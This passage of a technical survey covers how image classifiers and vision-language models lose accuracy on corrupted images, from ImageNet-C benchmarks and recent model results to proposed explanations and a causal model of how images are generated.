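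The ranking of models can depend on how the corruptions are weighted. ResNet-18 has a lower mCE than VGG-19 (84.7 against 88.9), but VGG-19 has a lower corruption error in fog (75 against 78), so it would be the better choice if fog were the main concern. A developer who knows the conditions at a particular site can recompute the average with suitable weights if the published results include the error for each corruption.

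*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) argues that the quality of a robustness estimate depends heavily on which corruptions a benchmark includes. It defines two corruptions as overlapping when networks' robustness to one is correlated with their robustness to the other. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise, so a method that helps with noise in general improves results on a fifth of the corruptions in its score.

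Which network appears more robust can depend on which simulated corruptions are used. Wang and colleagues tested networks on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C̄, whose designers chose its ten corruptions to look as different as possible from ImageNet-C's 15. VOLO-D5 was more accurate than MaxViT-L on ImageNet-C (66.1% against 63.8%) but less accurate on ImageNet-C̄ (64.9% against 70.8%). Both networks were trained only on ImageNet, so neither had an advantage from extra data.

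### From the 2021 review to DINOv3

The review by Drenkow and colleagues covers 53 studies published between 2013 and July 2021. Of these, 38 concerned image classification, four object detection and two segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. Among the classification studies, 28 reported ordinary accuracy, while only seven reported mCE and two the robustness score. Twenty-five studies looked only at sensor corruptions such as noise and blur, far more than looked specifically at weather and lighting.

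Of the 31 studies that compared several categories of corruption, noise was the most harmful in 20 and blur in five. In eleven studies, noise reduced accuracy by more than 20% relative to clean accuracy, and in six of these the reduction exceeded 30%. These losses remained after the researchers applied their proposed methods for improving robustness.

These counts show that large losses were common, but they do not give a typical loss, because the studies used different datasets and noise strengths. Some results were probably too favourable, because in ten of the eighteen studies that included corruptions in training, the test corruptions appeared to follow the same distribution as the training ones.

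Wang and colleagues later ran a large number of backbones through the same tests. A backbone is a pretrained network whose internal features serve as the starting point for other tasks. Four of their results on ImageNet-C show how much the gap had narrowed:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Gap (points) | Robustness score | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.1% | 46.4% | 33.7 | 0.58 | 68.0 |
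| ConvNeXt-L | 86.3% | 63.2% | 23.1 | 0.73 | 47.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 88.0% | 72.4% | 15.6 | 0.82 | 35.2 |
| BEiTv2-L | 87.4% | 77.8% | 9.6 | 0.89 | 28.6 |

This ResNet-50 is four points more accurate on clean images than the one in the 2019 paper, so the two have the same architecture but different trained parameters. The other three networks were trained on larger datasets before their final training on ImageNet. ConvNeXt-L and BEiTv2-L differ by only about one point on clean images but by nearly 15 on corrupted ones. Clean accuracy therefore doesn't explain most of the difference in corrupted accuracy between strong networks, although it did between AlexNet and ResNet.

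Wang and colleagues found that mCE fell roughly in line with size for networks with up to about 100 million parameters. Adding more parameters beyond that reduced it little further. They also checked whether the networks' confidence matched their accuracy, using the expected calibration error, which is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. VOLO-D5 had one of the lowest mCEs among the networks trained only on ImageNet, but its calibration error on ImageNet-C was about 2.3 times AlexNet's. A network can thus be more accurate on corrupted images even though its confidence is a poorer guide to when it is wrong.

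The scores improved again in 2025. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 7 billion parameters on images without labels or captions. They then froze the network, trained a single linear layer on clean ImageNet images to assign the labels, and measured an mCE of 19.6. In the same test, PEcore scored 22.7, the earlier DINOv2 scored 24.1, and SigLIP 2 scored 30.0. PEcore and SigLIP 2, which learned from images paired with text, were slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images.

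DINOv3's mCE of 19.6 corresponds to an error of roughly 15% on corrupted images, if the calculation used AlexNet's published errors. Its clean error is 11.6%, so the gap would be about 4 points, compared with 37 for the ResNet-50 of 2019. The comparison is approximate because Siméoni and colleagues used images of 512 × 512 pixels, which is larger than older networks usually receive. It also doesn't show why DINOv3 is so robust, since the network is much larger than its predecessors and was trained largely on images from the web, where blurred and noisy pictures are common.

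Small average losses can still conceal larger ones for particular corruptions. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six models from the CLIP and DINOv2 families. Such a model turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs can use for classification or for estimating depth. The researchers applied nine common alterations and measured the loss of accuracy on ImageNet for two classifiers built on these embeddings:

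| Alteration | CLIP ViT-L/14, loss in points | DINOv2 ViT-g/14, loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| Defocus | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Frost | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| JPEG compression | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Contrast | 1.1 | 0.2 |

Blur reduced accuracy the most here, while noise, the most harmful category in most of the older studies, reduced it little. These losses are not comparable with those on ImageNet-C, because the corruption strengths came from ranges that Liu and colleagues chose to reflect realistic image editing. The table also does not show that DINOv2's embeddings are better than CLIP's, because the DINOv2 classifier had a layer trained on labelled images, while the CLIP classifier matched images to class names without any training on ImageNet.

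Liu and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no labels. They create several altered versions of an image, compute an embedding for each, and find the radius of the smallest ball that contains them all. A radius of 0 means the alterations had no effect on the embedding, and the maximum is 1. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew, but the radius did not fully predict accuracy. For CLIP, defocus produced the largest radius, but glass blur reduced accuracy the most.

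### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. Some of its accuracy comes from answers it can guess from the question alone, and corrupting the image makes no difference to those. This complicates measuring the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families, nine of which make up the main comparison. It used 42 image alterations at three strengths and seven that are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. The questions came from two existing tests: 869 from MMBench, which depends heavily on the image, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which requires more reasoning. The study also ran each model without the image, which lowered accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro.

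On MMBench, most of the mildest alterations lowered a model's accuracy by no more than one point, but a few others did much more harm. The worst of the 133 settings lowered accuracy by 26 to 34 points, depending on the model, and the largest losses came from resampling the image and from elastic distortion. The mildest glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, five times as much as the strongest reduction in brightness (1.6 points).

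Saxena and colleagues infer that these models cope well with changes in appearance but poorly with changes in spatial structure. They suggest that distortions within small patches disrupt the features the models extract from each patch, but their experiments do not test this directly. Their finding that visual severity is a poor guide to difficulty may have a simpler explanation, because the severity levels of different corruption programs do not share a common scale. Glass blur even did less harm at the high setting than at the low one.

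Some of the 133 settings are not natural corruptions. Turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points and mirroring it lowered accuracy by 6.9, but mirroring can change the correct answer to a question about left and right, and the benchmark kept the original answers. Small differences on MMMU-Pro also call for caution because, with 532 questions and an accuracy of about 35%, the standard error of a single result is about 2 points.

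Saxena and colleagues also report mCE values, as low as 62.9 on MMBench. Their reference model there is Gemma-3-12B, which answers 85.3% of the clean questions correctly, so this figure is not comparable to an mCE of 62.9 on ImageNet-C.

In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called Bench-C. They tested three small models on 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six existing tests, under 19 corruptions at five severities. They then kept 849 questions, favouring those on which the models' answers changed with the corruption and those that differed in content from the rest. The 13 models they then tested on Bench-C therefore lose more accuracy than they would on a typical set of questions.

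Those losses ranged from 4.0 points for Falcon2 to 11.5 for Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen2.5-VL was also the most accurate model on clean images, at 66.7%, compared with 44.1% for Falcon2. Falcon2 therefore had fewer correct answers to lose, and some of them were probably lucky guesses, which are no less likely on corrupted images.

Sui and colleagues also tracked individual answers. Across all models and corruptions, 12.0% changed from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right. The average loss of 7.2 points is the difference between these two figures, and it understates how unstable the answers were. Even when a model's answer stayed correct, the probability it assigned to that answer often fell.

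Neither benchmark covers the strongest models of late 2026, so their figures should not be used to estimate how those models perform. Smaller tests add little evidence. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, blurred 100 images that two compact models had both interpreted correctly, and each model then failed on three. This sample is too small to show which model is more robust to blur.

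### Simulated corruptions and real photographs

Nearly all of these figures come from simulated corruptions. Their practical value depends on whether a model that does well on artificially corrupted images also does well on photographs that differ naturally from its training images.

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, which included simulated corruptions and natural shifts such as newly collected photographs and video frames. After controlling for clean accuracy, they found that robustness to the simulated shifts often brought little or no robustness to the natural ones. Most techniques for improving robustness did not help on the natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which helped in several cases but left much of the accuracy loss in place.

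Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues disputed this in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021). They assembled four new datasets with real changes in style, blurriness, location and camera operation, and found that improvements on artificial benchmarks can carry over to real shifts. Training on artificially altered images, which Taori and colleagues had found mostly ineffective, helped with changes in texture and fine image detail but not with changes in geography. No method helped with every shift.

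The two results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues asked whether simulated robustness carries over to natural shifts in general, and many of those shifts do not involve degraded images. Training on artificial blur has no obvious bearing on recognising a chair from an unusual angle. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues included real blur, where one would expect a benefit because it resembles one of the simulated corruptions. Wang and colleagues accept the criticism that synthetic datasets fail to measure generalisation to real shifts, but still recommend corruption tests as a standard part of evaluation.

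Siméoni and colleagues published results for DINOv3 and eight other networks, which allow a small check on more recent models. The results cover ImageNet-C and two sets of difficult real photographs. ImageNet-A contains natural images that classifiers tend to get wrong, and ObjectNet shows objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds.

| Network | Clean accuracy | mCE | ImageNet-A accuracy | ObjectNet accuracy |
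|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 | 86.9% | 79.0% |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 | 89.0% | 80.2% |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 | 81.7% | 66.4% |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | 88.0% | 27.1 | 81.3% | 68.4% |
| AIMv2 | 87.9% | 29.5 | 74.5% | 69.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 | 84.6% | 78.6% |
| Web-DINO | 85.9% | 31.2 | 71.6% | 69.7% |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 | 81.6% | 71.9% |
| Franca | 84.8% | 40.0 | 56.5% | 54.5% |

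DINOv2 has the third-best mCE but the second-lowest accuracy on ObjectNet. Across all nine networks, the rank correlation between mCE and accuracy is 0.45 for ObjectNet and 0.75 for ImageNet-A, counting a low mCE as good. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures give the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlations for clean accuracy are higher, at 0.80 and 0.85, so for these networks clean accuracy was a better guide than mCE to performance on the difficult photographs.

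Nine networks are a small sample, and the table doesn't show how real fog or blur affects accuracy, because neither set of photographs isolates them. Measuring those effects requires labelled photographs with real corruptions, which are scarce.

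## Why networks lose accuracy on corrupted images

During training, a network learns to use any feature that predicts the label in its training images, even one that fog or noise would destroy. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with an altered version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, in which the position of a single pixel encodes the correct digit. A network trained on these images can learn to use only that pixel, and it then does badly on images without it. In ordinary photographs, a network may rely on fine detail or surface texture in a similar way. Other explanations are based on the geometry of the classifier or on measurements inside the network.

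### Noise and the decision boundary

An image with n pixel values is a point in n-dimensional space, and a classifier divides that space into regions with different labels, separated by decision boundaries. Noise moves the image to another point, and the classifier makes a mistake if that point lies across a boundary. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses this geometry to connect errors under random noise with adversarial perturbations.

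Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance d from a correctly labelled image, and let w be the vector of length 1 that points straight towards it. Gaussian noise δ adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise along w, which is w·δ, brings the image closer to the boundary. This part is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian values whose squared weights add up to 1, so it is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, the error rate under noise is

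μ = P(w·δ > d) = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

If pixel values range from 0 to 1, the noise has σ = 0.1 and the error rate is 1%, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33 and the boundary is about 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 away.

The noise vector is much longer than that. Its typical length is σ√n, or about 39 for a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values. Almost all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect on the label. An attacker who knows w can put the whole change in the harmful direction, where a length of 0.23 is enough to change the label. Spread evenly over the image, a change of that length alters each pixel value by 0.0006, less than a fifth of one step in an 8-bit image.

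With many pixels and a 1% error rate in noise, even a flat boundary produces adversarial examples this close to the original, so they don't require an oddly shaped one. Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error by taking repeated small steps to increase the network's loss. For most images, the distance they found was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. In one ImageNet example, the formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to the label "miniature poodle", and the search found that label at 0.189. The search also found a different wrong label at only 0.024, so the flat boundary is an approximation.

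A second result, from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for a decision boundary of any shape. If a classifier has an error rate of μ (below one half) on copies of an image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. At least half of the noisy copies therefore have small adversarial perturbations, though the clean image does not necessarily have one.

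If the two kinds of error are linked in this way, moving the boundary further away should reduce both. Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images improved resistance to both noise and small attacks, as did adversarial training, which uses adversarially perturbed images. One adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception because it became more resistant to small attacks but not to noise.

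The link does not hold for corruptions in general. At the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 55.3% of images correctly, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tested an adversarially trained network on the full ImageNet-C. Its accuracy fell slightly on elastic distortion and JPEG compression and severely on some other corruptions. Their own network, trained on noise, did well on ImageNet-C and was also slightly more robust to adversarial attacks.

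The formula converts an error rate into a distance, but it does not explain why the boundary is so close. It also assumes that the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. Fog shifts all the pixels towards the same brightness, so its effects do not average out. Even a slight departure from independent noise can matter. Ford and colleagues trained a network on Gaussian noise and tested it on the most severe Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. It was 57% accurate when the noise was added directly, but only 10% accurate on the published images, which also contain light JPEG compression.

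### Reliance on fine detail

According to the frequency account, networks lose accuracy because of the patterns they use. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet images with either the high or the low spatial frequencies removed. Accuracy was over 30% on images with only low frequencies, which looked like blobs of colour, and reached 50% on images with only high frequencies, in which people could see almost nothing. Fine detail that people barely notice therefore carries a lot of information about the label, and nothing in ordinary training stops a network from using it.

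One experiment measured a trained network's sensitivity to different frequencies by adding wave patterns of different frequencies to the test images, one at a time and at the same strength, and recording the error rate. The ordinary network made many mistakes at all but the lowest frequencies. A network trained on images with added Gaussian noise made far fewer mistakes at high frequencies but more at the lowest ones.

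This suggests why protection against noise can do harm in fog. Because noise obscures fine detail first, a network trained on noisy images learns to depend on coarse patterns instead. Fog and loss of contrast mainly change the low frequencies, which are the ones this network now needs. Yin and colleagues tested the idea by training networks with a filter in front that let through only low or only high frequencies. These are the accuracies on ImageNet, averaged over the five severities for each corruption:

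| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76% | 74% | 71% | 75% |
| Gaussian noise | 45% | 70% | 49% | 40% |
| Glass blur | 42% | 52% | 60% | 35% |
| Fog | 57% | 47% | 40% | 65% |
| Contrast | 44% | 36% | 35% | 49% |

Like the noise-trained network, the low-frequency network gains accuracy on noise and blur and loses accuracy on fog and contrast, even though it was not trained on noise. The high-frequency network shows the reverse. These results are better evidence than a correlation between existing networks because the filter directly controls which frequencies are available.

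On CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, noise training raised average accuracy over the corruptions from 77% to 83%, but the mCE, with the ordinary network as the reference, fell only from 100 to 98. Noise training also lowered accuracy in fog from 90% to 72%. Because the ordinary network made few errors in fog, this drop nearly tripled the error rate there and offset much of the mCE improvement on noise.

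The frequency account works less well for low-frequency corruptions such as fog. In the experiment described earlier, training on noise with the spectrum of fog made accuracy in fog much worse, though it should have helped if frequency were all that mattered. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily but cannot ignore low ones, which carry most of a photograph's content. Fog also leaves only small differences between pixels, and a network that has learned to disregard small random differences may disregard these real ones too.

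Later comparisons also count against the simple rule that relying on high frequencies makes networks fragile. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 networks that shared the ResNet-50 architecture but differed in their training. They measured frequency bias as accuracy on filtered images relative to accuracy on clean ones. No single bias explained how well the networks generalised across clean, corrupted, stylised and adversarial images, and a bias towards high frequencies was associated with better generalisation. This result may still be compatible with a link between reliance on high frequencies and fragility, because a network that can use fine detail when nothing else is available need not depend on it otherwise. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found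 that the frequencies to which a network is sensitive vary with its dataset, training method and architecture. The trade-off between robustness to noise and robustness to fog may therefore differ between networks.

### Texture and shape

Texture is a more specific candidate for the fragile pattern. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) compared people with convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply small learned filters across the whole image. They used style transfer, which gives one picture the surface appearance of another, to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50, a CNN, only 22.1%.

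Networks can classify many ImageNet images correctly from texture alone. A network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right label among its five best guesses for 70.0% of the images, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. Noise, rain and snow easily distort such local patterns but leave an object's overall shape mostly intact, so Geirhos and colleagues expected a network that relied on shape to be more robust.

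They tested this with Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer predicts the label. A ResNet-50 trained on it chose the shape in 81% of the images whose shape and texture conflicted. Training on both the stylised and the ordinary images lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 69.3, although the training images contained none of the test corruptions. However, the network trained only on stylised images did worse than the ordinary one when the researchers blurred the test images by removing high frequencies. They suggest that the paintings contain too much fine detail and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges.

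Stylised training changes two things at once, however. It makes the network prefer shape, and it also makes the training images much more varied. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two by training on edge maps, which show outlines without any texture. They used a small ResNet and 20 ImageNet classes, and every network also trained on ordinary photographs. The middle columns count answers on 100 images with conflicting cues:

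| Additional training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Photographs blended with stylised edge maps | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps increased the preference for shape more than training on stylised photographs did, yet accuracy on corrupted images fell slightly. The most robust network had only a weak preference for shape. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylisation helps because it varies the appearance of the training images, and that the preference for shape is a by-product. Taking the styles from other ImageNet photographs instead of paintings worked nearly as well.

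Two newer studies question whether the original test measured texture bias correctly. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the conflicting texture also filled the background, so it covered more of the image than the shape did, and that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy after a smoothing filter reduced texture, but only 28% after the researchers cut the image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. On the shuffled images, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62%.

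These percentages show that the older network needed intact local structure far more than people did. They do not alone show that local shape matters more than texture, because the two treatments were not equally strong. By the study's measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people often disagreed about which texture the original conflict images contained. Kim and colleagues built a new test from separate images of clear shapes and clear textures. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the old one, where 0.5 means no preference. The new figure also depends on the choice of images, because they selected classes that people and networks could recognise from one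 cue alone. Neither this study nor the one by Burgert and colleagues tested whether the cues explain losses on corrupted images. The edge-map experiment is the most direct evidence on that question, and it goes against the texture explanation.

### Shrinking variance in CLIP embeddings

A network can also fail on corrupted images even though its filters detect useful features in them. Mummadi and colleagues froze all the convolutional filters of a network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only the scales and offsets in its normalisation layers, which adjust the strength of each internal feature. The retraining used labelled images with the same corruption as the test images. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 77.3% under Gaussian blur, and from 61.3% to 82.7% under speckle noise. The filters therefore already responded to features that survive these corruptions, but the network had given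 those features too little weight. In some networks, accuracy also falls because the normalisation statistics no longer match the images.

Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, measured what corruptions do to the final embeddings of CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. CLIP scales every embedding to length 1 and picks the class whose text embedding is most similar. With C classes, z̄_c as the average embedding of class c and z̄ as the average over all images, the variance between classes is

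V_between = (1/C) Σ_c ‖z̄_c − z̄‖².

The variance within classes, V_within, is the average squared distance of an image's embedding from its own class average. Both V_within and the variance between classes, V_between, shrank as severity increased, for every type of corruption, so embeddings became more alike whether or not the images showed the same kind of object. Bao and colleagues call this variance collapse. Over 76 test settings on CIFAR-100-C (15 corruptions at five severities, plus clean images), accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with V_between and 0.86 with V_within.

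They explain the shrinkage with a simplified model of two classes. Before scaling, an image's features consist of a class signal, which is +m or −m; irrelevant features such as the background, with total squared size a; a shift sδ that the corruption adds to every image alike; and random noise with squared size s²b. The severity is s. The total squared length is then L = ‖m‖² + a + s²‖δ‖² + s²b, and scaling to length 1 gives

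V_between = ‖m‖²/L and V_within = (a + s²b)/L.

As the corruption takes up more of the fixed length, less remains for the class signal. For example, with ‖m‖² = 4, a = 4, ‖δ‖² = 6 and b = 2, V_between falls from 0.50 on clean images to 0.25 at s = 1 and 0.10 at s = 2. V_within falls from 0.50 on clean images to 0.375 at s = 1 and 0.30 at s = 2.

Shrinkage alone does not necessarily cause errors. In these formulas, the shared shift δ lowers both variances by the same factor, so the classes stay equally well separated relative to their spread. Only the random part reduces the ratio V_between/V_within, which falls from 1 to 0.67 and 0.33 in the example. The shift can still cause errors by making every image more similar to the text embeddings of some classes than to those of others.

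The correlation of 0.98 therefore describes the drop in accuracy well but is weaker evidence of its cause, since anything that weakens the class signal would lower both accuracy and V_between. A stronger test is to increase V_between and see whether accuracy recovers. Bao and colleagues did this by adjusting CLIP during use, and accuracy improved on several benchmarks. However, *Uniformity First* (2025) reports that such methods, including Bao's, do not help with every corruption and architecture.

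### Robustness early in training

Networks that contain robust features but give them little weight may have acquired or lost those features at a particular stage of training. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared a ResNet-18's internal features for clean and corrupted versions of the same images throughout training. In the layers nearest the input, these features were most similar early on and then diverged, especially when the corruption was severe. The deeper layers showed no such steady decline in similarity.

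Yang and colleagues then intervened by freezing early layers taken from different points in training and retraining the rest of the network. When the frozen layers came from early in training, perturbing the input raised the network's loss more gradually. Two training methods follow from this result. One stops updating the early layers after a few passes through the data, and the other resets them to an earlier state and then trains them very slowly. On ImageNet-C, the first raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 39.2% to 42.5%, and the second raised it to 43.1%. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, average mCE also fell by between 0.6 and 11.5 points for all five other architectures they tested. The resulting networks made fewer errors on images with added middle- and high-frequency wave patterns, which fits the frequency account.

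These experiments support the claim that later training of the early layers reduces robustness, but give less support to the claim that robustness emerges early in training. Yang and colleagues froze the layers at different points from the start of training to epoch 40 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), and robustness declined slightly the later they froze them. Freezing the layers at the start, when their filters are still random, therefore worked at least about as well as letting them learn first. Much of the benefit may come from preventing the early layers from specialising in clean images, rather than from preserving something they have learned.

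Adding the method to other training techniques often lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by about two points. The gains were also small on ACDC, a set of real driving scenes in bad conditions. The score for labelling every pixel, averaged over fog, night, rain and snow, rose by 0.1 points for one network and 0.7 for another, but both did worse in rain.

### Which corruptions each account covers

These accounts explain noise best and fog least well.

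| Account | Corruptions it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary distance | Gaussian noise and, roughly, other noise that is independent between pixels | Fog, contrast and blur, which change an image systematically |
| Spatial frequency | Noise, most blur and pixelation; also the harm that noise training does in fog and low contrast | Training on noise with the spectrum of fog makes fog harder |
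| Texture | In principle noise, rain and snow, which disturb surface detail | Stronger shape preference does not reliably help, and stylised training alone made blur worse |
| Variance collapse | All 15 types in the benchmark, measured in CLIP | Describes the loss without showing why one corruption does more harm than another |
| Fading early robustness | Simulated corruptions that alter local image detail | Little improvement in real bad weather |

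## A causal model of image generation, with corruptions as rare outcomes

Drenkow and colleagues' 2021 review models the process that produces an image, whereas the explanations so far concern what a network does with a finished one. It defines a corruption by how improbable its cause was. Drenkow and colleagues present the model as a conceptual framework rather than a new theory, having found no suitable alternative in the literature.

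### The variables and their equations

The model has eight variables, which a system for reading street signs can illustrate. The task, T, is the question someone wants answered about an image, such as "Which sign is this?" Nothing in the model causes T. Each of the other variables has an equation that gives its value from its direct causes and a random term ε, which plays the same role as U in the dusk example:

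- Appearance conditions, E_A = α(T, ε_A). These are the weather, the lighting and other nuisances that change how things look. The task affects them because, for example, a system for reading signs at night will receive dark scenes.
- Distractors, E_D = β(T, E_A, ε_D). These are other objects that may hide the sign or draw attention from it, such as a parked van. They depend on the weather too, since umbrellas come out in the rain.
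- Concepts, C = γ(T, E_A, ε_C). These are the things the task is about, here the signs. Snow is a nuisance to someone reading signs but a concept to someone deciding which roads to plough. The weather can also affect the concepts, as when frost switches on an electronic ice warning.
- Sensor, S = ψ(C, E_D, ε_S). The camera captures the scene, with its own position, lens and noise.
- Rendering, R = ρ(S, ε_R). Software compresses or restyles the picture, or leaves it alone.
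- Image, X = λ(R, ε_X). This is the output of the rendering step.
- Label, Y = κ(T, X, ε_Y). The label depends on the image and on the question, so one photograph can have the label "stop sign" for one task and "two cars" for another.

If the random terms are independent, the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable:

p(T) · p(E_A | T) · p(E_D | T, E_A) · p(C | T, E_A) · p(S | C, E_D) · p(R | S) · p(X | R) · p(Y | T, X).

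An intervention replaces one of these factors and leaves the others as they were.

The printed sensor equation omits E_A, so fog can affect the image only by changing which signs and distractors are present. If two streets have the same sign and the same van, the model gives their photographs the same distribution even when one street is foggy. This is probably an oversight, because the review also describes scenes as composed from all of these variables before the camera captures them. Adding an arrow from E_A to S, so that S = ψ(C, E_D, E_A, ε_S), fixes the problem. It also lets the model represent an automatic camera lengthening its exposure at dusk.

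Five familiar corruptions fit into the corrected model as follows:

| Corruption | Variable | How it reaches the image |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | E_A | Scatters light between the sign and the lens |
| Van in front of the sign | E_D | Blocks part of the sign from the camera |
| Motion blur | S | The exposure is long for the speed of the objects or the camera |
| Photon noise | S | Few photons arrive, often because E_A is dark |
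| JPEG compression | R | Software discards detail after the camera has recorded it |

Some corruptions are harder to assign to a cause. The review attributes low contrast to the sensor, while Hendrycks and Dietterich and Becker and colleagues proposed two other causes. The choice matters more in a causal model than in a taxonomy because a corruption's probability depends on its cause. If haze causes low contrast, for example, then the relevant probability is that of haze rather than that of a bad sensor. The review also lists line drawings and cartoon versions under rendering, though few people would describe a cartoon as a degraded photograph.

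### The tail definition

In this model, a corrupted image is one that results from an improbable value of E, S or R while the process runs as usual. For the appearance conditions, a value e counts as a corruption if

p(E_A = e) < δ

for some small number δ. The values below the threshold form the tail of the distribution. A robust network copes with images from the tail as well as with ordinary ones.

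The probability refers to the population distribution, not to any dataset. If snow has zero probability under the assumed process, Drenkow and colleagues regard testing on snowy images as a distribution shift.

The definition covers the conditions under which an object is photographed, but not the object itself. A rare type of sign photographed on a clear day is therefore not a corruption.

### Corruption, shift and attack

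Suppose the assumed process covers street signs in one part of Florida, where snow is a rare value of E_A. If the developer moves the cameras to another country, the weather, scenery, signs and languages on them all change together, and so does the joint distribution. Drenkow and colleagues classify the snow as a corruption and the move as a distribution shift.

Two years later, Drenkow and Unberath (2023), in *RobustCLEVR*, turned these distinctions into short definitions. RobustCLEVR is a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, to which a rendering program applies corruptions according to a chosen causal graph G. The definitions refer to p_G, the joint distribution that follows from the graph and its equations:

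| Case | Definition | Example for Florida street signs |
|---|---|---|
| Long tail | A sample that is rare under a joint, marginal or conditional distribution | Snow covers a sign |
| Distribution shift | Any change in the marginal or conditional distribution of a variable | The cameras move to Norway |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) | A concept or condition to which p_G gives no probability | A new type of sign that the assumed process did not include |
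| Adversarial | An intervention do(X = X′) on the image itself | An attacker alters the pixels in the file |

Drenkow and Unberath treat the out-of-distribution (OOD) case as an extreme form of distribution shift. They define OOD relative to p_G, whereas many benchmark designers call a corruption OOD because it is absent from the training sample.

The 2023 definition of the long tail is broader than the 2021 definition of a corruption because it can include rare concepts and conditions that are rare only in a particular context. For example, snow might appear in 10% of a Norwegian camera's pictures overall but rarely in those taken in July.

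Some attacks change the scene rather than the image file. The 2021 review counts a patch attack, such as a sticker on a sign, as an intervention on the environment, so it acts on the same part of the graph as a van or a splash of mud. The sticker differs from the mud most clearly in that it depends on the network, because an attacker designs it for a particular network or family of networks. In a graph that included the network's parameters, an arrow would run from them to the sticker but not to the mud.

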